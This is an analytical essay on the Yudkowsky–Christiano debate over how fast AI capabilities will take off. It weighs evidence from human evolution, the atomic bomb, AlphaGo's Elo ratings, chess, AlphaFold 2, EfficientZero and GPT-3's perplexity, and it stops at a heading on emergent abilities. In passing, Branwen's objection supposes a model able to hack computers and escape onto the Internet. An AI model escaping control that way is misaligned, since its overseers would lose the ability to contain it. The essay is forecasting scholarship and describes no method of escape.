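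The answer depends partly on the timescale. Yudkowsky treated 10,000 years as an eyeblink in evolutionary time. It is 0.2% of five million years, and the same share of the seven decades people have worked on AI is about seven weeks. But 10,000 years is some four hundred human generations. Much of our impact also came from things that required no new genes, such as growing food and passing on knowledge. The change in the brain made these possible, but most of the impact came long afterwards. An AI might go through the same stages much faster, though we can't infer from the human case how much faster.

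The existence argument still holds despite all of this. Something not very different from a chimpanzee can do almost everything people do, and Christiano never showed that AI developers can't find a design with the same property. But the argument doesn't cover the order in which developers will find different designs. Yudkowsky's case requires them to find such a design before weaker systems have had years to change the economy, and the history of apes is weak evidence that they will.

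### The reactor, the Wright Flyer and the bomb

Engineers, unlike evolution, were trying to make the first reactor, plane and atomic bomb work, so Christiano can't dismiss these cases as by-products. In 1942, physicists in a squash court at the University of Chicago built the first nuclear pile to go critical, meaning its chain reaction could sustain itself. Yudkowsky said there had been an almost critical pile "one hour earlier". Earlier experiments with nuclear systems had produced hardly any net power. The pile's behavior changed abruptly at the threshold, even though its builders had changed the pile itself gradually. Yudkowsky used the same physics as a model of an AI that improves itself.

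The Wright brothers also built prototypes, but none that flew 80% slower than their successful plane. Yudkowsky credited their success to their focus on stability and their use of a wind tunnel. If he was right, a few insights turned a machine that didn't work into one that did.

Both devices started working suddenly but became important slowly. The Chicago pile powered nothing, and the bomb came more than two and a half years later. The Flyer, as Christiano said, needed a lot of improvement before it became important. These precedents show that engineering has thresholds, but they count against Christiano's forecast only if an AI, unlike a plane, can go from barely working to overwhelming power without years of further development. Yudkowsky believed it could. He said that if AGI were just like coal, nuclear weapons or viral biology, he would not be far more worried about it than about those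 things. His forecast therefore rests mainly on what he thinks is special about AI, and less on the precedents.

The atomic bomb is the hardest case for Christiano, because people used it as soon as it worked. He called it the "outer limit" of what he found plausible for AI, a case where somebody can spend $100 billion for a chance at a decisive advantage. He thought Yudkowsky's forecast went well beyond that limit.

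Christiano said the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars. The usual estimate is about $2 billion at the time, or around $30 billion in 2021 prices, which is consistent with his figure. He first said that the United States was practically outspending the rest of the world on "killing people technology" and that the project took a large fraction of those resources. He corrected himself almost immediately, saying that the American share of world munitions spending was more like 35% and that the project was only a couple of percent of total munitions spending. He gave no source for either share, so both are best treated as rough estimates. If he meant a couple of percent of the American total, the project took less than 1% of the world's.

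The correction helps Yudkowsky. Christiano had argued that it was no coincidence that the country spending the most on weapons got the bomb. But if the project took only a few percent of that spending, nearly all weapons spending was going elsewhere when the decisive weapon arrived. The exact percentage hardly matters here. Still, $30 billion was a large investment, and no small group could have done the same thing in secret on a tiny budget.

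Whether the bomb was a discontinuity depends on the measure. Destruction per bomb rose enormously, since one plane could now do what had previously taken a fleet. Destruction per dollar did not clearly rise at first, because the cost of the whole project was spread over only a few bombs. Suppose a project costs $20 billion before it produces anything, and each bomb then costs $100 million. The first two bombs would cost an average of about $10 billion each, but after a thousand bombs the average would be $120 million. Christiano similarly said that after a few more years and another few tens of billions, the bomb would have been a significant improvement in destruction or deterrence per dollar, "but not totally insane".

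Yudkowsky thought this kind of accounting could explain away anything. To illustrate, he applied it to the atomic bomb. The bomb arguably hadn't changed the outcome of the war, he said, and Japan had been bluffed into thinking that the United States could drop one every week. He added that there was surely some graph on which nuclear weapons continued an existing trend.

Destruction per dollar is still the right measure for Christiano's economic claim, because it shows whether the bomb gave its owner far more than the same money would have bought in ordinary weapons. By that measure, the first bombs were not a great shock. Destruction per bomb matters more to a country defending itself, because it has to stop every plane. The comparison with AI also favors Yudkowsky in one respect. Running another copy of a trained system costs very little compared with training it, so the average cost per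 copy would fall much faster than it did for bombs.

### Secrets away from the crowd

Yudkowsky borrowed Thiel's idea of secrets, which Thiel had used to explain why innovation had slowed in rich countries, to explain where a decisive AI might come from. The bomb's small share of military spending is an example of the pattern Yudkowsky had in mind.

On the first night, Yudkowsky noted that many technologies began as unprecedented prototypes within large fields. The Wright Flyer was a tiny part of all research on ways to travel, and the first atomic pile was a tiny part of all military research. He thought AI could follow the same pattern, and that companies might put a trillion dollars into what looks like AI research while a prototype outside that main effort ends the world. In his view, the amount of other research would not rule this out, just as other companies' spending of billions on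 better software did not rule out AlphaGo, because no other team of about fifteen people with a big company's computing power was building a system like it.

Yudkowsky's argument therefore works even if investors don't ignore AI, as long as they spread their money too thinly for two well-funded teams to be working on the same crucial idea. Christiano argued that for it to work, people would have to be neglecting the whole problem of gaining a decisive advantage, not just missing a slightly cleverer design.

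Yudkowsky returned to the subject in November, asking whether Christiano's view depended on the path to world-changing AI running through the profitable mainstream rather than "a weird corner". Christiano agreed that his view relied on something like this (Christiano and Yudkowsky). He expected anything that led to transformative AI to have more work behind it than language models had in 2021, when that field was three or four orders of magnitude smaller than semiconductors. The method wouldn't already have to be the most profitable way to do anything. Many people would get extremely excited if it came within a factor of four of the best methods in how much data it needed for a task people cared about. He thought a new method might still appear suddenly, but only after speculative investment in it.

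He also said that a big AI application built on clever insights from an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his assumption, and that a single example would be enough as the stakes approached those of transformative AI. The assumption is therefore testable, at least in principle, but the test becomes decisive only rather late.

Yudkowsky was less certain about secrets than his rhetoric suggests. He conceded that the path to AGI might run through work that investors were already rushing to fund, though this sounded a little less like the history he knew, in which someone usually had to depart a little from popular forecasts. He added that perhaps people just pay more attention to the interesting cases in history. That possibility is a real problem for his argument because people remember the Wright brothers but rarely write books about the thousands of small projects that led nowhere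 or the crowded industries that improved by a few percent a year.

One reader objected in the comments that Yudkowsky had misdescribed the slow view. The reader said that view allows for secrets and rules out only a single big one that takes the world both to 30% annual growth and to Dyson spheres. Different companies could each discover medium-sized secrets worth a billion dollars or so, and these could add up to faster and faster growth. The reader thought the real question was how lumpy takeoff would be.

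The best reply to the argument from secrets is that secret discoveries are compatible with a slow takeoff if each one is small. Suppose that each discovery raises world output by 10%. Doubling output then takes between seven and eight discoveries, so about two a year would produce a four-year doubling, even if each one surprised everybody outside the company that made it. If a single discovery doubles output within a year of its release, and growth until then was ordinary, takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition. Since there can be many secrets in both cases, Yudkowsky has to show that the largest secret is far bigger than the rest. The atomic bomb and the human brain show that this can happen, but a handful of famous cases isn't enough to estimate how often it does.

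### The complaint about "reference class tennis"

Another reader was frustrated with both sides of the debate and called much of it "reference class tennis". One side compares AI to semiconductors, the other compares it to the first reactor, and the exchange can go on forever because nothing determines which comparison is right. This reader wanted more "gears-level" modelling, meaning an account of how the parts of a system produce its behavior, so that changing a part changes the prediction. A third commenter pointed out that such models are hard to discuss because the audience has to learn many of the parts before it can see how they relate to the question, and many people lose interest before then.

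The complaint is fair about most of the technological examples. Nobody in the logs offered a rule for deciding whether AI is more like planes or bombs, and the two men could draw opposite lessons from the same plane. Cotra noticed that each thought both evolution and the history of technology supported his view. Yudkowsky also saw part of the problem. He asked Christiano to imagine a mirror-image essay that would treat fast takeoff as the default, show one by one that the arguments for slow takeoff might be wrong, and be about as persuasive as Christiano's own.

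Both men offered mechanisms as well as examples. Christiano's was competition for profit, and Yudkowsky's was a core of general ability that, once a system has it, works across many fields at once. They argued about elephants, birds and synapses to try to find out how one jump to such general ability had happened.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano had a calculation of how quickly humans should have evolved if brain size were the main thing. Yudkowsky faulted Christiano for not deriving a curve from the human case, and said he had argued that way himself in an earlier paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Cotra had already looked there for the calculation and found only qualitative statements. When she asked for one, Yudkowsky described the graph he would draw, with the benefits of intelligence on one side and the energy cost of a larger brain on the other, but he had no citation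 ready. Cotra suggested that brains might have taken a few million years to grow because intelligence didn't matter much for survival and selection for it was weak, but without the calculation nobody could say whether a few million years was too slow.

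## Go, protein folding and Atari as test cases

Christiano had a calculation for Go, though not for human evolution. Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory. Programs played it poorly for decades because it has an enormous number of possible positions and it is hard to tell who is ahead in any of them. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) described this as the first defeat of a human professional on a full-sized board, "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away". In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one.

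AlphaGo had two neural networks and a search procedure. One network suggested promising moves, the other estimated who would win from a given position, and the search used both to look ahead. DeepMind first trained the program to imitate human experts and then improved it through games against itself.

AlphaGo was one of Yudkowsky's main examples of a small change breaking a trend, and he said it had caught people who accepted Hanson's arguments off guard. Christiano replied on the first night that Yudkowsky was significantly overestimating the jump, but granted that takeoff would be extremely fast if AI's ability to improve AI rose the way DeepMind's game programs had. The size of the jump and its cause therefore both matter.

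### From stones to Elo points

Go players measure differences in skill by the number of handicap stones the weaker player must place on the board before the game starts to make it even. Amateur ranks, called dan at the higher levels, are about one stone apart, while professional ranks are much closer together.

An Elo rating measures skill from results alone. A player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)), where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. Leads of 200, 400 and 800 points give expected scores of about 0.76, 0.91 and 0.99.

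Christiano's first calculation, on 21 September, measured playing strength in stones. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, and by 2012 they had reached an amateur rank of 4 to 5 dan. DeepMind estimated that the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four to five stones stronger than that, and Christiano attributed one of those stones to greater computing power. That version was within one or two stones of the best humans. At the old rate, programs would have passed the best humans between about 2017 and 2019, so AlphaGo did so only one to three years early. Christiano thought the prediction that this would take another decade was just a really bad forecast and shouldn't have such a huge effect on Yudkowsky's view.

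AlphaGo kept improving quickly after it beat Lee. Christiano estimated that DeepMind's best later system gained about eight more stones, which put it seven to ten stones ahead of the trend. He thought computing power explained about three of those stones. That left DeepMind perhaps six years ahead of the trend, or about five years ahead of its nearest competition.

Yudkowsky distrusted handicap stones as a measure of progress in Go. He asked what a graph of chess progress would look like in pawn handicaps, and worried that someone had adjusted the measure in hindsight until past progress looked predictable. To him, going from a 5-dan amateur to a top professional in four years was "a HELL of a leap". He also doubted that the earlier programs had played at 5 dan, except perhaps under narrow test conditions. He found a further eight stones of improvement hard to believe, because he wouldn't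 have been shocked to learn that even perfect play couldn't beat Lee if Lee received a nine-stone handicap.

Christiano answered that by "stone" he meant a fixed number of Elo points, equal to one stone at amateur level. The graph behind his trend was also from 2014, before AlphaGo existed, so nobody had made it with hindsight. He then redid the calculation in Elo:

1. DeepMind's conversion made one stone worth about 230 Elo points, and he put the earlier rate of progress at about 200 points a year.
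2. The later DeepMind system was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, and 3,200/200 is 16 years of progress.
3. It had taken about five years, so the system was 11 years ahead of schedule.
4. At least two of those years came from better hardware during play, and games between versions of the same program exaggerate differences at the top of the scale. He thought this left seven to nine years.

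He later said his best guess, all things considered, was probably ten years, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5". He didn't explain the last increase.

### Checking the calculation

The system Christiano called AlphaZero was AlphaGo Zero, the subject of the paper he linked. DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which had learned Go without any human games, in October 2017. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero that December, extending the same method to other games.

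*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the linked paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, gives ratings that can be used to check his figures for each version. The table uses his rate of 200 points a year and assumes that Crazy Stone was the best program of 2012. Google DeepMind (2017) put Crazy Stone at about 1,900 points.

| Version | Date | Elo rating | Points above Crazy Stone | Years of earlier progress | Years ahead of trend |
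|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | October 2015 | 3,144 | about 1,240 | 6 | 3 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | March 2016 | 3,739 | about 1,840 | 9 | 5 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals online) | January 2017 | 4,858 | about 2,960 | 15 | 10 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | about 3,290 | 16 | 11 |

Christiano's gap of 3,200 points is about right, but his eight extra stones fit less well. At 230 points a stone, AlphaGo Zero was about nine stones above AlphaGo Fan but only about six above the version that beat Lee. The lead also depends on the age of the Crazy Stone version that DeepMind tested. If it was newer than 2012, DeepMind gained the same points in less time, and every lead in the table is too small.

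The trend is the weakest input. It comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a report by Katja Grace that MIRI released on 2 August 2013. That is even earlier than Christiano said, which helps his answer about hindsight. But the report can't show what happened in the two years before AlphaGo. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* quotes Grace on her data sources, which included David Fotland, who wrote a leading Go program. He warned that the data were poor before programs began playing on KGS, an online Go server, because programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings.

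The result depends heavily on the trend, which is uncertain. If programs had been gaining 150 points a year, AlphaGo Zero would be 16 years ahead instead of 11. At 300 points a year, it would be less than six years ahead. Christiano's figures don't quite agree with each other. One stone a year at 230 points a stone is 230 points a year, which would put AlphaGo Zero about nine years ahead.

His allowance for hardware seems generous for the later versions. AlphaGo Lee ran on 48 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Zero used four and beat it by 100 games to none. Even without looking ahead, playing only the move its network gave the highest probability, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 3,055. That is more than 1,100 points above Crazy Stone, and extra computing power during play can explain very little of the gap. Computing power used in training may explain more, since the final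 system learned from 29 million games against itself over about 40 days.

His allowance for inflated ratings is more reasonable. The 100 straight wins show that AlphaGo Zero was far stronger, but they don't establish the 1,446-point lead that the ratings imply. A player with an 800-point lead would win 100 games in a row more than a third of the time. Both men agreed that Elo ratings become hard to trust far above human level.

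Yudkowsky's suspicion about stones was partly right. According to the blog post *truth from zero* (2017), AlphaGo Zero's rating was over 1,500 points above the best human players, so those players were rated at most about 3,700. Programs gaining 200 points a year from 2012 would have reached that level in about 2021. By this measure, DeepMind beat the best humans about five years early, compared with one to three years when Christiano counted in stones. Christiano said he had understated how much of the gap was getting up to Lee's level. Nobody had drawn the graph to explain AlphaGo away, but measuring in stones made the jump look smaller. A lead of about ten years is a fair estimate, with several years of uncertainty either way.

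### A large laboratory in a small field

Christiano's main explanation was still that a large laboratory had taken over from individual programmers. One programmer had done most of the work on Zen, a leading program, whereas AlphaGo took far more engineering than any earlier attempt. He thought one could have roughly predicted the result from how Go skill depends on research spending, but he didn't offer a formula.

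AlphaGo supports Christiano's claim that neglected problems are easier to make progress on, but it isn't evidence for his separate prediction that AI as a whole won't be neglected by the time it transforms the world.

If twenty people start working on a problem that has occupied one programmer, they multiply the effort by about twenty. If they join a field of two thousand, they add 1%. A newcomer would have to be enormous to do to AI as a whole what DeepMind did to Go. But a small team can multiply the effort on one neglected idea within a crowded field, and Yudkowsky expected a decisive AI to come from that kind of work.

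DeepMind's experiments also give some idea of how much the extra effort helped. Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same set of games to see which changes mattered. Switching to a residual network, in which information can skip over layers, raised AlphaGo's rating by more than 600 points. Using a single network to choose moves and judge positions, instead of a separate network for each, added about another 600. At the old rate, each gain would have taken three years. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that a small change in design can have a large effect.

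Go was unusual partly because its researchers could borrow residual networks from image recognition, where many more people were working. Part of the jump was therefore a small field catching up with a larger one. General AI has no larger neighboring field from which to borrow better neural networks. Researchers in a neglected area of AI can still borrow from the rest of AI, so this argument makes a repeat of AlphaGo unlikely only at the leading edge of the areas where many people work.

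Steady improvement can still be very fast. AlphaGo Zero's skill rose smoothly during training, but it went from random moves to beating AlphaGo Lee in 36 hours. Christiano's concession matters because if an AI system could improve AI research by practicing on its own, as AlphaGo Zero practiced Go, people would have almost no time to react, even if its progress were smooth. This kind of practice was possible because Go has exact rules and every game ends in a clear result, but much of AI research has neither.

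### Chess as a comparison

Chess is a useful test of Christiano's explanation because people had worked hard on chess programs for decades before DeepMind tried. On 20 September he asked Yudkowsky what he expected the graph of chess progress to look like, and whether neural networks caused a noticeable jump. Yudkowsky guessed that the graph would jump slightly with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, then level off, then jump again with DeepMind's programs. He held this view weakly because he couldn't remember anyone saying that the chess trend had broken upwards. He also pointed out that DeepMind was aiming for a simpler and more general program rather than the strongest possible chess player.

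The chess record looks more like what Christiano expected. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* used the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list and found no jump of more than ten years' progress in the best program's rating between 1984 and 2018. The most notable jump, in 2008, was equal to four years' progress and came long before AlphaZero.

AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Its score of 64% is equivalent to a lead of about 100 Elo points. The LessWrong post *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares versions of Stockfish from about 2013 and 2021 and gives two estimates of the gain between them, 379 and 631 points. Chess programs were therefore improving by roughly 50 to 80 points a year, so AlphaZero's lead was equal to one to two years of progress. Grace, in *Time for AI to cross the human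 performance range in chess*, reports a rating just below 3,500 for AlphaZero in 2017, though she read it off a small figure with unclear labels. The best program on the Swedish list had 3,529 points in 2019 and 3,558 in July 2020.

The same laboratory, using closely related methods, got about ten years ahead in Go and one or two years ahead in chess. The comparison is imperfect because strong chess players draw many games, which can hide differences in skill. DeepMind's emphasis on generality may also have made its programs somewhat weaker, and ratings from different sources may not be comparable. But the difference between the two games is large and in the direction Christiano predicted, and it is probably his best evidence from games.

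Hardware mattered in chess too. The same LessWrong post attributes 30–50% of chess programs' progress over those eight years to faster computers and the rest to better algorithms. A smooth rating curve can come partly from steady growth in computing power, so it doesn't show that each new idea was small.

### AlphaFold 2

Protein folding is harder for Christiano to explain, because DeepMind had many competitors. A protein is a chain of small units that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In a contest called CASP, held every two years, research groups predict shapes that experimenters have found but not yet published. Each prediction gets a score from 0 to 100, based roughly on the share of units placed close to their true positions.

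For about a decade, the best median score on the hardest proteins was about 40 or lower. DeepMind's first AlphaFold scored just under 60 in 2018, ahead of nearly a hundred other groups. AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020, and its median over all the proteins was 92.4. Researchers consider a score of around 90 comparable with results from laboratory methods.

Yudkowsky said that AlphaFold 2 shocked the field even though the first version had already done so. He thought its parts probably had precedents scattered around AI research, but that only DeepMind knew how to combine them into something so complicated. AlphaFold 2 also fit his argument about precursors. The first AlphaFold scored about two-thirds as high as AlphaFold 2 on the hardest proteins, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape.

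AlphaFold 2's lead over the trend depends on where the trend starts. Scores barely improved in the contests before 2018, and at that pace the two DeepMind systems together made decades of progress. But after the 2018 result, a forecaster could have drawn a new line starting in 2016 and rising by about 10 points a year. That line reaches nearly 80 in 2020, and AlphaFold 2 was less than a year ahead of it. The big surprise was the change in trend in 2018, which gave forecasters two years' warning, though it was only one new data point and many of them didn't believe the faster pace would continue.

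The large-laboratory explanation partly works for protein folding, since most of the other groups were academic and had much less engineering support. But it is weaker than in Go, because dozens of teams had worked on the problem for years and biologists had wanted a solution for half a century. If one company can get so far ahead despite that much interest, a field needs to be very crowded before Christiano's argument applies.

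On the first night, Yudkowsky asked whether AlphaFold 2 already counted as a weird prototype that had jumped to a giant impact, or whether Christiano would reject it because it hadn't doubled world output. Christiano said he had no idea what the system was good for or how many people worked on the problem, and guessed that its value was pretty small. A small value would make AlphaFold 2 unsurprising under his rule, which compares value with research costs. His guess now looks wrong about scientific value. Biologists routinely use AlphaFold's predictions, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. AlphaFold 2 was a clear jump in ability, but its economic value is much harder to estimate, so it doesn't settle whether Christiano's rule failed.

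### EfficientZero

On 3 November 2021 Yudkowsky brought up a new result that, if true, struck him as "straight-up falsifying Paul's view as applied to modern-day AI". A program called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari video games from very little experience. The benchmark, Atari 100k, allows a program 100,000 steps in each game, about two hours of play, and compares its scores with a human's. EfficientZero's average score was 2.7 times the previous best, and its median was 2.8 times.

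Yudkowsky considered this kind of learning the most AGI-like part of current research, and he believed DeepMind had put substantial effort into it. EfficientZero built on DeepMind's MuZero, which learns a model of a game and uses it to plan ahead. MuZero trained its model only on rewards and on estimates of good moves and positions, which gave it just a few numbers to learn from at each step. EfficientZero also compared the model's prediction of the next situation with what happened, which gave it hundreds. Beth Barnes, another researcher in the chat, called this "a super obvious thing to do" and wondered why DeepMind hadn't already tried it.

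Yudkowsky didn't think the ratio of scores meant much. He wanted to know how much more experience the previous best program would need to match EfficientZero. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that a version of MuZero that learns repeatedly from its old games would need about four times as much. That is a much fairer comparison than Yudkowsky's first one, which set MuZero's 200 million frames of training against EfficientZero's 100,000 and made the gain look about two-thousandfold.

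Christiano thought the true gain was probably somewhat larger than fourfold but said it didn't falsify his view. He guessed that the previous two years had brought improvements of about fourfold and twofold, so another fourfold gain wasn't astonishing. MuZero hadn't held the record on this task when it came out. The best result in late 2020 came from SPR, a program by a much smaller academic group, which predicted more about each coming situation but didn't plan ahead as MuZero did. EfficientZero combined the two approaches. Christiano thought that simply combining the earlier methods would have beaten the record by a wide margin, which suggested to him that the record had not been hard to beat.

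He also went through the results game by game and judged that 8 of the 27 showed large progress that was clearly faster than before. He warned against reading that count as evidence that overall progress was small.

Christiano's answer depended on DeepMind not having tried very hard. If it had put as much work into this problem as the new paper's team and failed, he would have given a similar project only a 10–20% chance of making big progress. Ngo objected that this didn't fully defend Christiano's view, because DeepMind thought that learning from little data and doing well on Atari were both important on the way to AGI, so by Christiano's reasoning it should have been working on the problem. Christiano thought there was about a 50% chance that DeepMind considered this benchmark uninteresting. Rohin Shah, who worked there, was fairly confident that at least some of his colleagues cared about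 it.

Yudkowsky readily accepted that the area had been neglected. He said that if a big jump was possible because nobody had worked hard on a prototype for two years, the same could happen with the research that leads to AGI. This argument is stronger than his original claim of falsification, because the explanation for discounting EfficientZero also describes how his own scenario would begin. Christiano replied that research close to transformative AI would be at least a thousand times less neglected than these Atari experiments. He would be very surprised, for example, if the paper turned out to be crucial to making robots work.

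Christiano didn't accept that he had to "defy or excuse" the EfficientZero result. His view made large jumps less likely as more people worked on a problem, but never impossible. Yudkowsky couldn't gain much by pointing to single events that Christiano had given a 10% chance, unless Yudkowsky had given them a higher chance without losing too much on the ordinary results. Suppose Christiano gives each new result a 10% chance of being a big jump and Yudkowsky gives it 20%. One jump doubles Yudkowsky's standing relative to Christiano's. Each ordinary result then divides it by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so six ordinary results cancel the jump. Working out whom EfficientZero favored would require counting the ordinary results as well, and nobody in the chat had done that.

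Yudkowsky then applied the same argument to a graph of benchmark progress that he had earlier posted as possible evidence for Christiano. He argued that if EfficientZero was weak evidence about Christiano's view because Atari wasn't profitable, so were most of the results on that graph. Christiano replied that most things people work on a lot do improve gradually, and that even EfficientZero was gradual compared with Yudkowsky's stories about transformative AI. He conceded that if Yudkowsky's expectations were just a bit more spread out than his own, the result was "definitely evidence" for Yudkowsky, but he preferred to make predictions in advance. Yudkowsky complained that whenever he tried to name a future event that would test Christiano's view, he was told that the present world was too unlike the conditions Christiano had in mind.

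## Steady scores and sudden abilities in language models

Language models came closer to Christiano's conditions than Atari programs did, because by 2021 companies were spending heavily on them and selling access to them. A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. OpenAI released the best-known one, GPT-3, in May 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. Given a few examples in its prompt and no further training, GPT-3 could translate, unscramble words or add three-digit numbers.

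Each man thought GPT-3 supported his view. Yudkowsky listed it with AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 among the developments that had surprised Hanson's followers, and said that a lot of abilities seemed to "simultaneously click" between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Christiano said GPT-3 was much closer to what he had expected than to what Yudkowsky's view implied.

They had already touched on how to measure the change in the September chat with Cotra (in Christiano and colleagues). Yudkowsky asked how Christiano would measure progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and whether the measure would capture the difference that many people said they felt. Christiano preferred to discuss a particular application, and pointed out that spending 100 times more is a lot more money. Neither thought GPT-3 was worth much yet. Yudkowsky compared it to a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations but is almost worthless because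 of the other 1%. Christiano thought the bigger problem was that GPT-3 was still really dumb.

### Perplexity and the smooth trend

Readers took up Yudkowsky's question in November, in the comments under the first log. They argued mainly about perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. Suppose a text has *N* words, and the model gave probability *p*₁ to the word that actually came first, *p*₂ to the second, and so on. Then

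perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(−1/*N*).

If a model gives the words of a three-word text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. This means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 2 bits per word in this example.

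*A survey on GPT-3* (2022) reports that GPT-3 had a perplexity of 20.5 on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, compared with 35.8 for the previous best model. The typical probability the best model gave to the correct next word therefore rose from about 2.8% to 4.9%, a gain of 0.8 bits per word.

Matthew Barnett posted a graph of Penn Treebank results in a thread titled with Christiano's remark, *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline than to Eliezer’s*. He thought GPT-3 was a discontinuity but "not a very shocking one", since ordinary progress would have reached the same score in another year or two. He first attributed the excitement to OpenAI's skill at marketing, but later withdrew the word "marketing". He suggested that OpenAI had seen a chance to put a lot of computing power into language models and get two years ahead of everyone else. A jump of this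 size would have been too small for AI Impacts to record in its survey.

### Branwen's objection

Gwern Branwen thought Barnett had given "a precise answer to the wrong question", because hardly anyone cares about perplexity for its own sake. He saw nothing in a score of 0.80 bits per character to explain why a model at that level is useful, while one at 0.90 is largely useless and one at 0.95 is a toy. He imagined questioning a forecaster who has only the graph. The forecaster can say that the line is straight, but not at what score a model could hack computers and escape onto the Internet, which ability will appear next, or how much money the next small improvement will earn.

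Branwen also rejected the marketing explanation. OpenAI had put the paper online without tweeting about it, and in his essay on the *scaling hypothesis* he recalled remarkably little interest from researchers. He thought GPT-3 had its impact because it continued a trend that most people had expected to stop, and because it showed abilities that nobody had predicted.

He accepted some trend lines. He thought Elo ratings were a much better basis for forecasting Go, because a Go program is meant to win games. He would gladly extrapolate a similar rating for the ability to take over the world, if one existed and rose smoothly. But the scores that came closest to measuring important abilities were "all wildly jumpy". He believed that perplexity looked smooth because it averaged hundreds or thousands of separate abilities, each of which improved slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so the average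 could hide jumps in individual abilities, just as total world output could hide jumps in its parts.

Barnett replied that he was only claiming the result was fairly predictable, and that he found GPT-3 very interesting. Branwen asked for a link to anyone who had predicted in 2018 what a model of GPT-2's size could do, or that a larger one would learn from examples in its prompt. Barnett had none, but argued that a failure to predict something counts against a theory only if its supporters were trying to predict it. He added that if the main lesson of GPT-3 was that trends continued, as Branwen himself had written, then the model was remarkable confirmation for people who extrapolate trends.

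Another reader, Edouard Harris, argued that believers in smooth trends probably weren't predicting models' abilities from their size because they couldn't, since such predictions would be extremely valuable, both commercially and for safety. He allowed that OpenAI had arguably made one by betting on scale, but this was a bet that models would become more capable in general. Branwen wanted to know which abilities would come when.

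Yudkowsky said that Branwen's questions showed why he had trouble betting with Christiano. He asked whether the gradualist's argument was "sort of a shell game", in which the abilities people notice are jumpy, somebody points to a smooth trend underneath them, and everyone is then told to expect AGI's visible effects to be gradual as well. He thought there might be plenty of smooth trend lines even as the world ended. He said people wanted to know the equivalent of when humans would land on the Moon, which they couldn't work out from a graph of brain size over the last million years.

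Christiano called this "totally bogus". He was happy to forecast what jobs AI would do, how much people would pay for it, or how it would perform on any existing benchmark, and he invited Yudkowsky to propose other measures if those were the wrong ones. This answers part of the charge, because these forecasts go beyond perplexity. But it doesn't help with an ability that nobody has yet thought to test or sell. Yudkowsky had raised this possibility on the first night (in Yudkowsky and Christiano), when Christiano asked whether graphs of loss against model size would look unusual as AI reached the core of general intelligence. Yudkowsky said the decisive technology might bring no big jump on existing tasks but might improve much faster on some task that wasn't yet popular.

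Another commenter explained that a smooth trend is useful when forecasters know which level on it matters. On a graph of Go programs' Elo ratings, they can draw a horizontal line at the level of human professionals and estimate when programs will start beating them. The number of wins would jump, but forecasters would know roughly when. Nobody knew where to draw such a line on a graph of perplexity. A different reader made a more modest case for the perplexity graph by comparing it to Moore's law, the trend towards more transistors on a chip. Nobody could have used Moore's law to predict the transistor density at which the iPhone would appear, but they could use it to predict that computing still had surprising progress ahead.

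### Thirty correct steps

Barnett and Branwen can both be right. Suppose a task takes *n* steps, the model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the model completes the task with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 30 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 4% | 0.003% |
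| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

When accuracy per step rises from 90% to 99%, success on the 30-step task rises from 4% to 74%. The perplexity of the correct steps is 1/*p*, so it falls only from 1.11 to 1.01. A small improvement in perplexity can therefore make a useless system useful. A forecaster who knows the number of steps, *n*, can calculate the success rate from the perplexity. Branwen complained that nobody knew *n*, or even had a list of the steps, for the abilities he cared about.

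How sudden the change seems also depends on how often people test for it. If the error rate per step halves every year, starting at 20%, success on the 30-step task goes from 0.1% to 4%, 21%, 47% and 69% in successive years. Anyone who tests models on the task every year gets a few years' notice, but a laboratory that trains only the first and last of these models will see a single leap. Harris wrote in the comments that laboratories increase the size of their models in big steps, so a new model can land halfway up the curve without warning. He thought this had happened with GPT-3 and arithmetic.

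GPT-3's arithmetic results are a useful check on the calculation. With examples in its prompt, GPT-3 got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80.4% of three-digit additions, 25.5% of four-digit additions and 9.3% of five-digit additions. If mistakes on each digit were independent and equally likely, accuracy per digit would be the same at every length. But the last three results imply per-digit accuracies of about 93%, 71% and 62%. Longer sums had more digits to get right, and GPT-3 was also less accurate on each digit. Multiplying probabilities therefore explains only part of the sharp drop, and a forecaster who relied on it alone would have expected GPT-3 to do much better on long sums than it did.

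### The dispute over emergent abilities

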